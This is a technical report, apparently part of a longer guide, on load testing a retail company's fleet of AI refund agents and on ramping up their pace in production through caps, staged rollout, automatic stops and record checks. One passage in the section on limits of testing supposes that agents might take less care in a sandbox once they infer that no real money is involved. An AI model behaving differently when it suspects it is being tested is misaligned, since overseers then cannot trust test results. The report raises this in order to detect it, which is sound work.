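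| System | Limit | Fleet, 24,000 writes an hour | Test, 48,000 writes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment provider | 5 refunds a second | 6.7 (over) | 13.3 (over) |
| Model provider | 2 million tokens a minute | 4 million (over) | 8 million (over) |
| Records service | 10 requests a second | 6.7 | 13.3 (over) |
| Login service, including 12 checks a second for others | 30 checks a second | 18.7 | 25.3 |
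| Employees correcting wrong refunds | 6 an hour each | 24 (four people) | 48 (eight people) |

The retailer can tell without a load test that the payment provider and the model provider would refuse requests at the fleet's ordinary pace. It should fix such problems first, or the test will stop at the first known limit and miss any failures beyond it. The rest of the plan assumes that the retailer has negotiated limits of 15 refunds a second and 10 million tokens a minute, and has upgraded the records service to 20 requests a second.

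The retailer also needs to test bursts separately, because an average rate doesn't show peaks. When a truck breaks down and 200 agents send refunds within ten seconds, the payment provider gets 20 requests a second, while a steady test at twice the normal rate sends only 13.3.

### Why twice the rate?

Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to run two stress tests as part of an annual self-assessment. One uses twice the highest number of messages that the firm sent and received in the previous six months, and the other uses twice its highest trading volume in that period. Firms must run the tests without affecting their live trading systems.

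The rule seems not to have changed since its adoption. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission delegated regulation supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2017) dealt with a different article, on real-time monitoring. In a February 2026 briefing for national supervisors, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), restated the test at twice the six-month volume. It called message tests relatively straightforward and tests of the full cycle, from creating an order to processing the completed trade, more complex. For trading volume, it asks firms for a "reasonable level of assurance". Similarly, the retailer can easily send 48,000 requests an hour, but following each refund through to the customer's record takes more work.

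The EU rule also covers a firm's safety controls. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, lists price limits, caps on messages and throttles on repeated automatic orders among them. A load test of an agent fleet should also include the fleet's safety controls. For example, a monitor that checks every refund before it goes out is another system the agents share.

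The retailer can't copy the formula exactly, because its past volume comes from supervised work. Doubling the trial's 180 writes an hour gives 360, which would expose almost none of the failures in this report. The retailer has to double its forecast of 24,000 instead. The factor of two is a convention that leaves room for growth and forecast errors, but nobody has shown that it is right for agents. The EU's parallel rule for trading venues, reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, starts from a past peak and increases the number of messages.

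ESMA also expects firms to test again after any change that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, such as retraining a model or replacing a data feed. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. New instructions or a new model version could also change how the retailer's agents behave, for example by leading them to read twice as many records before each refund.

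### Building a copy that can fail

The test environment needs the same limits and delays as the real one. Salesforce advises companies to simulate outside services that they can't include in a test. The retailer's simulated payment provider should refuse requests above 15 a second, take two seconds per refund and handle idempotency keys as the real one does. If it accepts everything at once, the test will pass because those limits and delays are missing.

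The test also has to include the load from other users of each shared system. If it omits the 12 credential checks a second that the website and the warehouse make together, the login service will seem to have room for another 16.7 checks a second, when it really has room for only 4.7. The copied customer data should also include busy records. If 100 of the 10,000 real records receive half of the writes, the test has to concentrate its writes in the same way.

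If a company can only afford a test environment a tenth of the real size, it has to divide the number of records by ten as well as the load. The chance that a write conflicts with another is about λw/K, where λ is the number of writes an hour, w is the conflict window in hours and K is the number of records. Dividing only λ by ten would make that chance ten times smaller, but dividing K by ten too keeps it the same.

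| | Full size | A tenth of the load, all the records | A tenth of the load and of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an hour | 24,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Records | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Other writes in a 60-second window | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of conflict per write | 4% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Conflicts an hour | 960 | 9.6 | 96 |

The smaller copy should have a tenth of the 10,000 records, with ten busy ones instead of 100, and the conflict window has to stay at 60 seconds. The team can then multiply the conflicts it finds by ten to estimate the number at full size. If it keeps all 10,000 records and multiplies by ten, it will predict 96 conflicts an hour when the real fleet would have 960.

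A small test environment reproduces queues less accurately than conflicts. At 48,000 writes an hour, the simple queue model used earlier gives an average response time of 0.15 seconds for the upgraded records service. If the team divides both the traffic and the service's speed by ten, the average rises to 1.5 seconds and about a quarter of requests exceed a two-second timeout, compared with one in 600,000 at full size. If the team reduces only the traffic, hardly any queue forms. The retailer can therefore use a small environment to test for conflicts, but it should test overload at full size. It should also test bursts with the whole fleet, because a correlation of 0.1 between agents makes their combined load 1.7 times as variable with 20 agents, and 4.6 times as variable with 200, as if the agents acted independently.

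### Recorded actions or live agents?

The easiest source of load is the log of actions that employees have already approved. A program resends those requests faster, without using a model. However, a week of supervised work contains only 7,200 writes, which last nine minutes at 48,000 an hour, so a longer test has to repeat the log. The program needs new order and customer numbers on each pass, because otherwise it resubmits the same refund requests and creates thousands of false duplicates.

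Speeding up the log also hides conflicts. To get from 180 writes an hour to 48,000, the program would have to run the log 267 times as fast, so an agent that originally wrote 60 seconds after reading would write after 0.22 seconds. λ would rise 267-fold and w would shrink by the same factor, so the chance of a conflict per write would stay at the trial's three in 10,000. The test would produce about 14 conflicts an hour instead of the 3,840 that the formula predicts for real agents at that rate.

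The load test should start the recorded complaints closer together without changing the timing inside each one, except to remove the time the agent spent waiting for approval. The retailer would start one complaint every 0.15 seconds and keep the 60 seconds between an agent's read and its write.

A replayed action can't respond to what happens in the test. If the provider refuses a refund, the replay moves on to the next logged action. A compromise is to replay only the model's outputs. The agent's software runs normally, including its retries, idempotency keys and tool connections, but each call to the model returns a stored answer after a realistic delay. This tests everything around the model at little cost, but it stops working when an agent meets a situation that the recording doesn't cover, such as a refusal in a task where the original refund succeeded. Mazumder and Lia's tests did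 the opposite, running live models on recorded tool responses, which is useful for studying a model's judgement but puts no load on the tools.

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Can it react to errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of approved actions | Very low | The same requests every time | No |
| Live software with recorded model outputs | Low | High, apart from small differences in timing | Only through automatic rules such as retries |
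| Live agents in a sandbox (an isolated copy) | 480 million tokens an hour at the doubled rate | Low, since the model may choose differently each time | Yes |

The retailer can combine the methods. To reach 48,000 writes an hour, it needs 400 agents that each write once every 30 seconds. It could run 380 agents with recorded outputs and 20 live, which would use 24 million tokens an hour instead of 480 million. The live agents would face the same queues and refusals as a full fleet, so the team could see how they respond.

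If the provider refuses refunds and ten of the 20 live agents switch to store credit, the team can rerun the test with half of the fleet requesting store credit. That would be 6.7 requests a second, far more than a service built for one request a second could handle. But 20 agents are a small sample, and ten switching is consistent with anywhere from about 27% to 73% of the fleet doing so. With only 20 live agents, the test also puts too little load on the model provider to test its limits. To test those, the retailer could run all 400 agents live for ten minutes, which would use about 80 million tokens.

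### How a load test can hide delays

The simplest load-testing program sends a request, waits for the reply, records how long it took and sends the next. This is a closed workload, in which the program slows down whenever the system does. Gil Tene, a software performance engineer, named the resulting error coordinated omission because the program skips measurements when the system is slow.

Suppose a load-testing program is set to send the upgraded records service one request every 0.075 seconds, or 48,000 an hour. During the test, the service stalls for a minute. The program waits for the response, records it as taking 60 seconds, and then continues. Its report for the hour shows one slow request among more than 47,000, and the 99th percentile (the time within which 99% of requests finish) is a fraction of a second.

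Customers would have kept complaining during that minute, so 800 requests would have been waiting when the service resumed. The service can finish 20 requests a second while 13.3 new ones arrive, so clearing the queue would take another two minutes, during which 1,600 more requests would have to wait. In total, 2,400 requests would be late, or 5% of the hour's traffic, and the true 99th percentile would be 48 seconds. This assumes that nobody gives up and retries, which would make the delays worse.

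In *Coordinated Omission*, Tene (2013) found a similar gap in published results for a program that writes log messages. A test thread normally made about one call every millisecond, but ten calls took more than half a second each. He calculated that the test had missed around 5,350 other measurements, all from the slow periods. Including them raised the delay that only one call in 10,000 exceeds to at least 35,000 times the published figure.

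Some measurement tools can estimate the missing values afterwards by assuming that requests would have arrived on schedule during the stall. In the retailer's example, this gives a 99th percentile of 24 seconds, half the true figure, because it leaves out the 1,600 requests that waited behind the backlog. The engineer Martin Thompson made the same objection in a reply to Tene, pointing out that the missing requests would have put more load on the system and might have made it collapse.

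It is better to send the requests on schedule in the first place, whether or not earlier ones have finished. In case the testing program falls behind, it should also measure each delay from when it should have sent the request, as Guindon (2024) recommends. He names Wrk2 and Hyperfoil as tools that address the problem.

Brooker simulated a server that was busy 80% of the time and took about 100 times as long as usual for one request in 1,000. The 99th-percentile latency was below 1 millisecond with a closed workload, in which a single client waited for each reply before sending its next request. It was above 25 milliseconds with an open workload, in which requests arrived whether or not earlier ones had finished. When he made callers retry after 15 milliseconds, the queue in the open workload grew without limit. A team that tests only with a closed workload could miss a complete failure as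 well as slow responses.

The mistake is common because many tools have it built in. Most of the load generators and benchmarks that Schroeder and colleagues surveyed in 2006 used closed workloads, and the documentation often didn't make this clear. emptysqua.re's *ycsb is obsolete* makes the same complaint about a popular database benchmark from 2010. Artillery, a company that sells testing software, says in *Understanding workload models* that a fixed number of connections or threads is the sign of a closed test. LiveKit's tool has a related weakness because it opens each new room only after the agent has joined the previous one. If joining slows down, the load also grows more slowly.

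An entirely open test would also be wrong for the retailer, since each agent waits for a reply before it sends its next request. Schroeder and colleagues built a generator for this situation, which takes a list of sessions, each with a start time and a series of requests. It starts every session on schedule, but within a session it sends each request only after the previous reply and a pause. The retailer can treat each complaint as a session. If it plans to cap its fleet at 400 agents, the test should use the same cap and count the time complaints spend waiting for a free agent.

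### Four ways to apply the load

Finding different failures requires different patterns of traffic. A step test raises the rate in stages and holds it steady at each one. A spike test applies a sudden burst, a soak test runs for many hours, and a recovery test causes and then removes a short disruption under load. The table gives a test plan for the retailer and the results it should require before removing any approvals.

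| Test | Load | Failures it can find | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 6,000, 12,000, 24,000 and 48,000 writes an hour, 15 minutes each | Refusals, long queues, conflicts | 99% of requests to the records service finish within two seconds, and no update disappears |
| Spike | All 400 agents restart and request a refund at once | Bursts that exceed a rate limit, agents that crowd one resource | All 400 refunds go out within two minutes, once each |
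| Soak | 24,000 writes an hour for 30 hours | Daily quotas, expired idempotency keys, memory leaks, growing backlogs | No queue is longer at the end than after the first hour |
| Recovery | 48,000 writes an hour, with a 30-second stall in the records service | Metastable failure | Response times return to normal within five minutes without help |

The step test also lets the team check its forecast. Conflicts should quadruple each time the rate doubles, from about 15 in the first 15 minutes to 60, 240 and 960. If they grow faster, slower responses have probably lengthened the conflict window. A measured curve is better evidence than a single count because it shows whether the formula fits this fleet.

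In the spike test, a provider whose token bucket holds 100 tokens will refuse about 300 of the 400 refunds at first. The bucket refills at 15 tokens a second, so the provider can accept the rest within another 20 seconds if the agents' software spreads out the retries. A burst like this is realistic for a fleet that a scheduler starts at midnight. Wilson advises against starting everything at once because real users arrive gradually and a burst produces misleading error rates, which makes sense when people phone a voice agent.

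Salesforce recommends soak tests of four hours or more, mainly to find problems such as memory leaks, but four hours may be too short for an agent fleet. With a quota of 500,000 requests a day, the retailer would not reach the limit until almost the 21st hour. If its payment provider deletes idempotency keys after 24 hours, as Stripe may do, the team should also leave some refunds unresolved for longer than that and then let the agents retry them.

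The result of the recovery test depends on how many retries the agents send. With up to three attempts per request, the load after the stall could reach 40 requests a second, but the records service can finish only 20, so the queue would keep growing until someone intervened. Even at the fleet's ordinary rate, three attempts per request would use the service's entire capacity and leave none to clear the backlog. If a retry budget allows one retry for every ten new requests, the load stays below 15 requests a second. About 440 requests would be waiting when the service resumed, and they would clear in less than a minute and a half.

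The team should write down its pass criteria before the test starts, because after seeing the results it may be tempted to accept a dozen lost updates. The only sensible limit for some failures is zero. For others, the limit depends on the work needed to correct them. Four wrong refunds an hour might be fine if one employee can correct six in that time.

### Causing faults on purpose

Load alone may not produce the rare events that lead to duplicate refunds. The team can cause these events with a proxy, a program that relays requests between the agents and a service.

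To imitate a lost reply, the proxy forwards a refund request, waits until the provider has completed it, and then discards the confirmation. If the proxy discards the request instead, no money moves, and an agent that retries without checking whether the refund went through will look correct. The proxy should also hold some requests until the agent's software has timed out, then deliver them, because an agent that checks before retrying still causes a duplicate if the original request arrives after the check.

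If the proxy discards the reply to one write in 20, a one-hour test with 48,000 writes produces 2,400 ambiguous results. If none of them leads to a duplicate, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one duplicate per 800 ambiguous results. At that rate, the real fleet's 576 ambiguous timeouts a day would cause fewer than one duplicate a day. Without the proxy, the test would produce only about 48 ambiguous results an hour, and a clean result would give a much weaker bound.

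The team should refuse requests in blocks, as happens when a quota runs out. It should refuse all refunds for ten minutes and record what the live agents do next, including which other tools they try.

To simulate a slow dependency, the proxy can delay every database reply by ten seconds for five minutes while the website and the warehouse keep working as usual. If their logins begin to fail, the delay has caused a cascade. The team should first introduce one fault at a time, so it can tell which one caused any damage, and then combine faults, since real outages often have more than one trigger.

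### Checking the records afterwards

Response times won't reveal a missing store credit. For that, the team needs invariants, which are statements that must hold in whatever order the agents acted. For the retailer they might be:

- No item has more than one compensation, counting refunds and store credit together.
- Every refund in the provider's ledger matches one in the customer database, and the reverse.
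- Every customer's balance equals the sum of the credits and debits recorded for that customer.
- No customer's refunds exceed the monthly limit.
- Every complaint ends with a payment, a rejection or a handover to an employee.

The team should run these checks after the queues have emptied, because a refund still in progress looks like a mismatch. It should compare individual refunds as well as totals, because the totals still agree if one customer gets $40 twice and another never gets the $40 they are owed. To test the checks, the team can plant a duplicate and a lost update in the data and see whether the checks find them.

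The team can identify lost updates by having each write add a unique entry to a list in the test records. If an agent received confirmation for an entry that is missing from the final list, another write erased it.

Some conflicts don't break any written rule. A serializability checker looks for them by checking whether the agents could have produced the same result by running one at a time. *Elle* (2020) describes a checker that looks for cycles in the order implied by the observed reads and writes. In the earlier write-skew example, neither agent saw the other's refund, so each must have run before the other. That is impossible, so the checker reports the short list of transactions that form the cycle, which shows a developer where to look.

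Any anomaly that *Elle* reports is real, and it had found anomalies in every database its developers checked. If it finds none, that is only tentative evidence for the database's claims. The checker considers individual objects and ignores searches. If the retailer's agents learn a customer's monthly total by searching for all of that customer's refunds, it could miss the write skew, but checking the invariant on the monthly limit would catch it.

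A developer also has to define what the checker counts as one transaction. An agent usually reads a balance in one database transaction and writes the new balance in another a minute later. Each may be correct by itself, so a checker that examines them separately finds no error when the write erases a credit someone else posted in between. The test log has to join all the reads and writes of one agent's task into a single transaction. That combined transaction still omits anything the agent retained from an earlier task.

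### What stays out of reach

A company often can't load test the outside services it depends on. LiveKit is unusually open to load testing, but it counts test traffic towards a customer's quotas and bills. It also asks for notice before tests with more than a few hundred simultaneous sessions, partly so that it doesn't flag them as anomalous. A payment provider would probably object to 48,000 artificial refunds an hour. The retailer's imitation provider can enforce only the limits the retailer knows about, so it can't reproduce any secret fraud rule.

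The same problem affects connections inside the company. A test environment is built from a list of systems, so it will lack any dependency that nobody listed. GitHub's outage of August 17 began in a helper program that its automatic scaling policy didn't monitor. A test copy without that program, or with a larger limit on it, would have passed. Comparing the list with a record of all the network connections that supervised agents make would find some omissions, but not a system that agents contact only after an error.

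Agents may also behave differently in a sandbox. If every customer is called "Test User" and all the complaints use the same ten sentences, an agent could infer that no real money is involved and take less care, or more. The team can check for this by comparing the sandbox with the supervised trial. If agents refund 60% of real complaints but 80% of artificial ones, or take half as many steps on the artificial ones, the load in the test doesn't reliably predict the real load. Real customers also respond in ways that a script doesn't. Someone whose refund is late may complain again, and the second complaint starts another agent.

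Little has been published on load tests of agent fleets. Wilson's and Salesforce's guides come from companies that sell the platforms or tools the guides describe, and neither guide reports how many failures such tests have found. No published study seems to compare a fleet's results in a load test with its later record in production. The evidence for the method comes mostly from web servers and databases, where coordinated omission and the difference between open and closed workloads are well established. It is still unknown how well a sandbox predicts what several hundred live agents will do after a shared refusal.

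## How can an agent's pace be raised safely in production?

A load test can't reproduce everything, so the first weeks without approval are also a test. How much damage the agents can do in those weeks depends largely on how fast they are allowed to act.

To stop requiring approval, the retailer must decide whether an agent may issue a refund without asking and how many refunds the fleet may issue in a minute. The supervised trial is good evidence for the first decision but almost none for the second, because the one approver never approved more than three writes a minute. The company can therefore end approval, have its software limit the fleet to three writes a minute, and raise that cap later.

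*CAPA*, by Liu, Scott and colleagues, describes the system that guards Google's datacenter networks. Before a program can take part of a network out of service, the system first checks whether the program has permission for the operation, then separately checks whether one more such operation would exceed the limits for the whole fleet.

In *Design for Recovery*, Joyner, McCune and colleagues recommend building update software to run as fast as anyone might ever need, then adding separate controls that slow it to what current policy allows. Google originally built the update tools for its own machines around one new system image a month, and exceptions for urgent security patches piled up until engineers redesigned the tools. An emergency release now uses the ordinary tools with a higher speed limit.

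### Doesn't a cap defeat the purpose?

At three writes a minute, the fleet would make less than 1% of the 24,000 writes an hour it is capable of. Companies also automate some tasks because people are too slow. In a history of its automation, Google describes moving its advertising databases to a platform that shifted programs between machines as often as twice a week. Switching to a backup database by hand took 30 to 90 minutes, while a program called Decider did it in under 30 seconds 95% of the time. Liu, Scott and colleagues concede that aggressive rate limits can create a "logjam" of urgent updates.

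But a cap limits how many actions happen in a given period, not how long each one takes. A limit of five database switches an hour wouldn't have slowed any single switch. Even at the old rate, the retailer's agent can also work nights and weekends, and the approver can do other work. Three writes a minute around the clock make 30,240 a week, 4.2 times the 7,200 made under supervision.

If a truck breaks down and 200 customers need refunds, the cap makes the last one wait 67 minutes. Google's engineers allow for such cases with overrides. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, describe a service that lets staff bypass a limit, for instance to patch a vulnerability faster, but every override has a maximum duration and expires automatically. The European Commission's rules for trading firms also allow temporary exceptions for specific trades, but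 only if the risk managers check them and a designated person authorises them.

The objection is strongest against a cap that nobody ever raises, so the retailer needs a schedule for raising it.

### Why a random 1% of the work misleads

Software companies often try a change on a small random share of traffic first. This works for bugs that affect each request independently, but it hides conflicts between agents. Conflicts scale as λ²w/K, so a random 1% of the writes over the same records produces only 0.01% of the conflicts, as in a scaled-down load test. If the agents instead handle all the work for a region with 1% of the customers, the number of records K shrinks along with the write rate λ, so each write is about as likely to conflict as it would be at full scale.

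| | Whole company | Random 1% of writes | Region with 1% of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an hour | 24,000 | 240 | 240 |
| Records | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Chance of a conflict per write | 4% | 0.04% | 4% |
| Conflicts an hour | 960 | 0.096 | 9.6 |

A team watching the random sample would wait about ten hours for one conflict. The retailer wants a fleet of agents because its employees can't make the other 99% of the writes. If they could, and wrote to the same records at the same time, the sample would be less misleading because the agents would conflict with employees instead of with other agents.

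Two agents can make 240 writes an hour, so half of the writes in any conflict window would be the agent's own. The true numbers in the last two columns are therefore about half those shown. A somewhat larger region is a better place to start.

Running the trial on a random 1% of customers, and including all of their complaints, would also keep the chance of a conflict at 4%. Customers in a single region share couriers and warehouses, so a regional trial includes the burst of complaints that follows a truck breakdown, but the region might lack the large business accounts whose records are busiest.

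Neither choice tests the company-wide limits. A region with a sixteenth of the customers sends at most 0.4 refunds a second to a provider that accepts 15. Daily quotas, the login service and bursts from all 200 agents will look equally harmless. To estimate the company-wide load, the team has to measure the region's use of each shared system and multiply by 16.

### A schedule for raising the pace

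The schedule below starts at the supervised pace and then doubles the number of customers at each stage. From the second stage on, each cap is twice the average rate, on the assumption that the busiest hour has at most twice the average traffic.

| Stage | Customers | Average writes an hour | Cap per minute | Expected conflicts an hour | Staff to correct wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As in the trial | Up to 180 | 3 | 0.05 | 1 |
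| 2 | One-sixteenth | 1,500 | 50 | 60 | 1 |
| 3 | One-eighth | 3,000 | 100 | 120 | 1 |
| 4 | One-quarter | 6,000 | 200 | 240 | 1 |
| 5 | Half | 12,000 | 400 | 480 | 2 |
| 6 | All | 24,000 | 800 | 960 | 4 |

The first stage removes approval but keeps the peak rate the same, so any new problems probably come from the missing approver or the longer hours. The last cap is 48,000 writes an hour, the same rate as in the load test, and the team shouldn't set a cap above a rate that has passed that test.

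Doubling the pace also makes the next stage easy to forecast. If the agents and everyone else together use less than half of a shared system's capacity at the busiest moment, the next doubling shouldn't fill it. The number of conflicts that version checks catch should double too. If it quadruples, agents in different regions are probably changing the same records, such as the stock level of a popular lamp.

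Each stage has to last long enough to include the events that cause trouble. A week includes seven daily peaks, seven quota resets and a weekend, but it may not include a routine deployment like the one that started GitHub's outage of August 6. In Google's cluster networks, an average cluster gets new controller software every two weeks and new switch software every four. A one-week stage would include a controller update about half the time and a switch update about a quarter of the time.

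It is safer to list the events and stay at the current stage until each has happened at least once. Waiting alone can still miss a fault that only a rare event triggers. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* quotes Google on its cloud outage of June 12, 2025. Google had released the faulty code region by region by May 29 without trouble, because the code ran only after a certain policy change and nobody made one during the rollout. The retailer's team can trigger some rare events deliberately, for example by changing the refund limit while only one region is exposed.

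The first stage lasts one week and the next four last two weeks each, so the fleet reaches full pace nine weeks after approval ends. The second stage produces about 504,000 writes. If none of them causes a duplicate refund, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one duplicate per 168,000 writes, or one every seven hours at full pace. That bound applies at full pace only if the chance of a duplicate per write stays the same, which is the reason for using a region.

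The team should move up a stage only if all of these hold:

- No customer got the same refund twice, and no update disappeared.
- Conflicts stayed close to the forecast.
- No shared system used more than half of its capacity at the peak.
- Employees corrected each day's wrong refunds by the end of the next day.

If one of them fails, the fleet returns to the previous stage while the team finds the cause. By then, the team can hardly go back to approving each write, because 12,000 writes an hour would need 67 approvers. Google also warns that people who no longer do a task by hand lose the ability to take over when the automation fails.

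### Which caps does a fleet need?

If an agent normally writes twice a minute, a cap of six writes a minute per agent would catch one stuck in a loop. But 200 agents at that limit could make 1,200 writes a minute, and starting more agents would raise the total. A fleet-wide cap of 800 writes a minute holds however many agents there are, but without the per-agent cap, one looping agent could use up the whole allowance. Google's network system therefore checks limits at every level, from a small group of switches up to the whole world, and an operation goes ahead only if it is within all of them. The retailer could set limits for each customer, each region and the company as a whole.

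The fleet also needs a concurrency limit, which, unlike a rate cap, automatically slows the fleet when a service slows down. A limit of 30 refunds in progress has no effect on an ordinary day, but it would hold the fleet to three refunds a second if each took ten seconds. Perot and Schulman give a similar example of allowing at most 5% of a datacenter's content delivery machines to reboot at once.

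The caps, like a retry budget, belong in software that all the agents share. The retailer could require every write to pass through a gateway, a program that alone holds the credentials for the payment provider. The gateway would then be a shared system too, so a bad setting in it could affect every write. For that reason, Perot and Schulman's team split their own service into parts and introduced changes to it slowly.

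Securities regulators require caps of this kind. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that give customers such access, to maintain controls "reasonably designed to systematically limit" their financial exposure. The rule's purpose, as quoted in *Market Access* by FINRA, the brokers' supervisory body, includes protecting other market participants and the stability of the financial system, so the rule treats the exchange much like a shared system. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year, according to FINRA's separate page, *Market Access Rule*.

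The EU's rules are more specific about pace. Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm, it must set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of its positions and the number of trading venues. The preamble calls for "cautious limits" and closer monitoring at deployment. The rules also require a throttle on repeated automatic orders, which shuts the system off after a set number of repetitions until a designated employee turns it back on. This throttle is aimed at failures like Knight Capital's. A rule doesn't guarantee that such failures will be prevented, however, since Knight's came almost two years after the SEC adopted its rule.

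### When should the fleet stop itself?

At the fleet's pace, a person who notices a problem after ten minutes has let 4,000 writes through. The EU rules require real-time alerts within five seconds, or about 33 writes, but someone still has to read the alerts. Overload can spread worldwide in a couple of minutes, according to Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*. The gateway should therefore act first and notify people afterwards. Perot and Schulman call this "automatic braking". Their service stops approving upgrades if recent ones broke the equipment.

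| Signal | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Services refuse more than 1% of requests in a minute | Halve the cap |
| Conflicts exceed twice the forecast over ten minutes | Return to the previous stage |
| One customer gets two refunds for the same item | Stop all refunds |
| A monitor sends no data for a minute | Stop all writes |

These thresholds are only a starting point. At the second stage, the forecast is ten conflicts in ten minutes, and chance alone would produce more than 20 about once every four days. At full pace, the forecast is 160 conflicts in the same period, and chance would almost never double it. The early stages need a higher multiple or a longer counting period so that the team doesn't get used to false alarms.

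The last row reflects one of Google's own outages. A planning error led automated systems to remove many working switches from a network. The monitoring raised no alarm because the probes that should have detected the loss ran on machines behind those switches and had shut down with them. Liu, Scott and colleagues concluded that rate limits wouldn't have stopped the removals, because the limits depended on the same health signal.

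The fleet's pace also needs a cap when it restarts. If a fleet making 24,000 writes an hour at full pace stops for an hour, 24,000 writes will be waiting. If it resumes at 30,000 an hour, it takes four hours to catch up, but the systems that just failed get only 25% more than their usual load.

### What happens to half-finished work?

EU trading firms must be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, an ability called "kill functionality". ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer to a question about the rule, describes this as essential for orderly markets. A firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel some and leave others. It must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and have a plan for the orders and positions that remain.

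The retailer's remaining work is harder to see than a list of open orders. If each complaint takes two 30-second steps with a write at the end of each, about 100 of the 200 agents are between their first and second writes at any moment. Stopping all the agents at once could leave 100 customers with refunds that were recorded but never paid, or paid but never recorded.

A gentler stop gives the agents no new complaints and lets them finish the ones they have. This takes up to a minute and adds about 300 writes. It suits a planned pause or a return to an earlier stage. It should not be used when the refunds are faulty, because up to 200 more would go out, worth up to $8,000 at $40 each. In that case, the gateway should immediately refuse all refunds, including automatic retries. The software should also pause the agents, as it would when a circuit breaker opens, so that they don't issue store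 credit instead.

The software then needs a list of every unfinished complaint and the last write that succeeded for each. It checks with the provider whether each refund went out, using the original idempotency key before that key expires, and then completes or reverses the remaining steps. At ten minutes each, 100 complaints would take an employee almost 17 hours, so the team should automate the simple cases. Google's network system can automatically undo an operation that fails partway, but when Liu, Scott and colleagues wrote, it couldn't undo one it had already reported complete.

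Google's *Lessons learned from two decades of Site Reliability Engineering* advises testing recovery mechanisms before an emergency. The simplest way to do this is to stop the agent by setting its usual rate cap to zero. Joyner and colleagues recommend the same approach for emergency releases, because a control that a team uses every week is more likely to work under stress.

### Did Google's limits work?

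Google began to limit its automation after damaging mistakes. An engineer tried to erase the disks of one rack of machines in its content delivery network, but a faulty query selected every machine in the network. The cleanup took two days. Perot and Schulman give the example of limiting the decommissioning of a datacenter's load balancers to 1% an hour. At that rate, a similar mistake would take 100 hours to reach every load balancer.

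Liu, Scott and colleagues describe a case in which the limits worked. A bug changed the planned state of every cluster network in the world, and automated systems launched a huge number of operations to match it. The limits let only a few through, and staff got an alert about the unusual backlog. A limit can make a runaway process visible because the work it holds back forms a queue.

Between 2018 and 2022, network incidents triggered by such operations fell by 73% relative to the size of Google's network, and their total duration fell by 82%, although one large outage made 2019 far worse than 2018. Google added the safeguards gradually and couldn't run a controlled trial, so the figures don't prove that the safeguards caused the improvement. Some rate limiting was already in place during most of the outages the team reviewed. In several of these "slow wrecks", each operation stayed within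 the limits while the network got steadily worse. A wrong refund policy could cause similar gradual damage at the retailer even with a cap, so the records need to be checked too.

All of this concerns conventional automation. According to NeuBird (2026), a company that sells AI tools for running computer systems, Google's reliability engineers use an AI agent during outages to propose actions from a limited, reversible set, and a person approves them. Much of Google's older automation runs without this approval.
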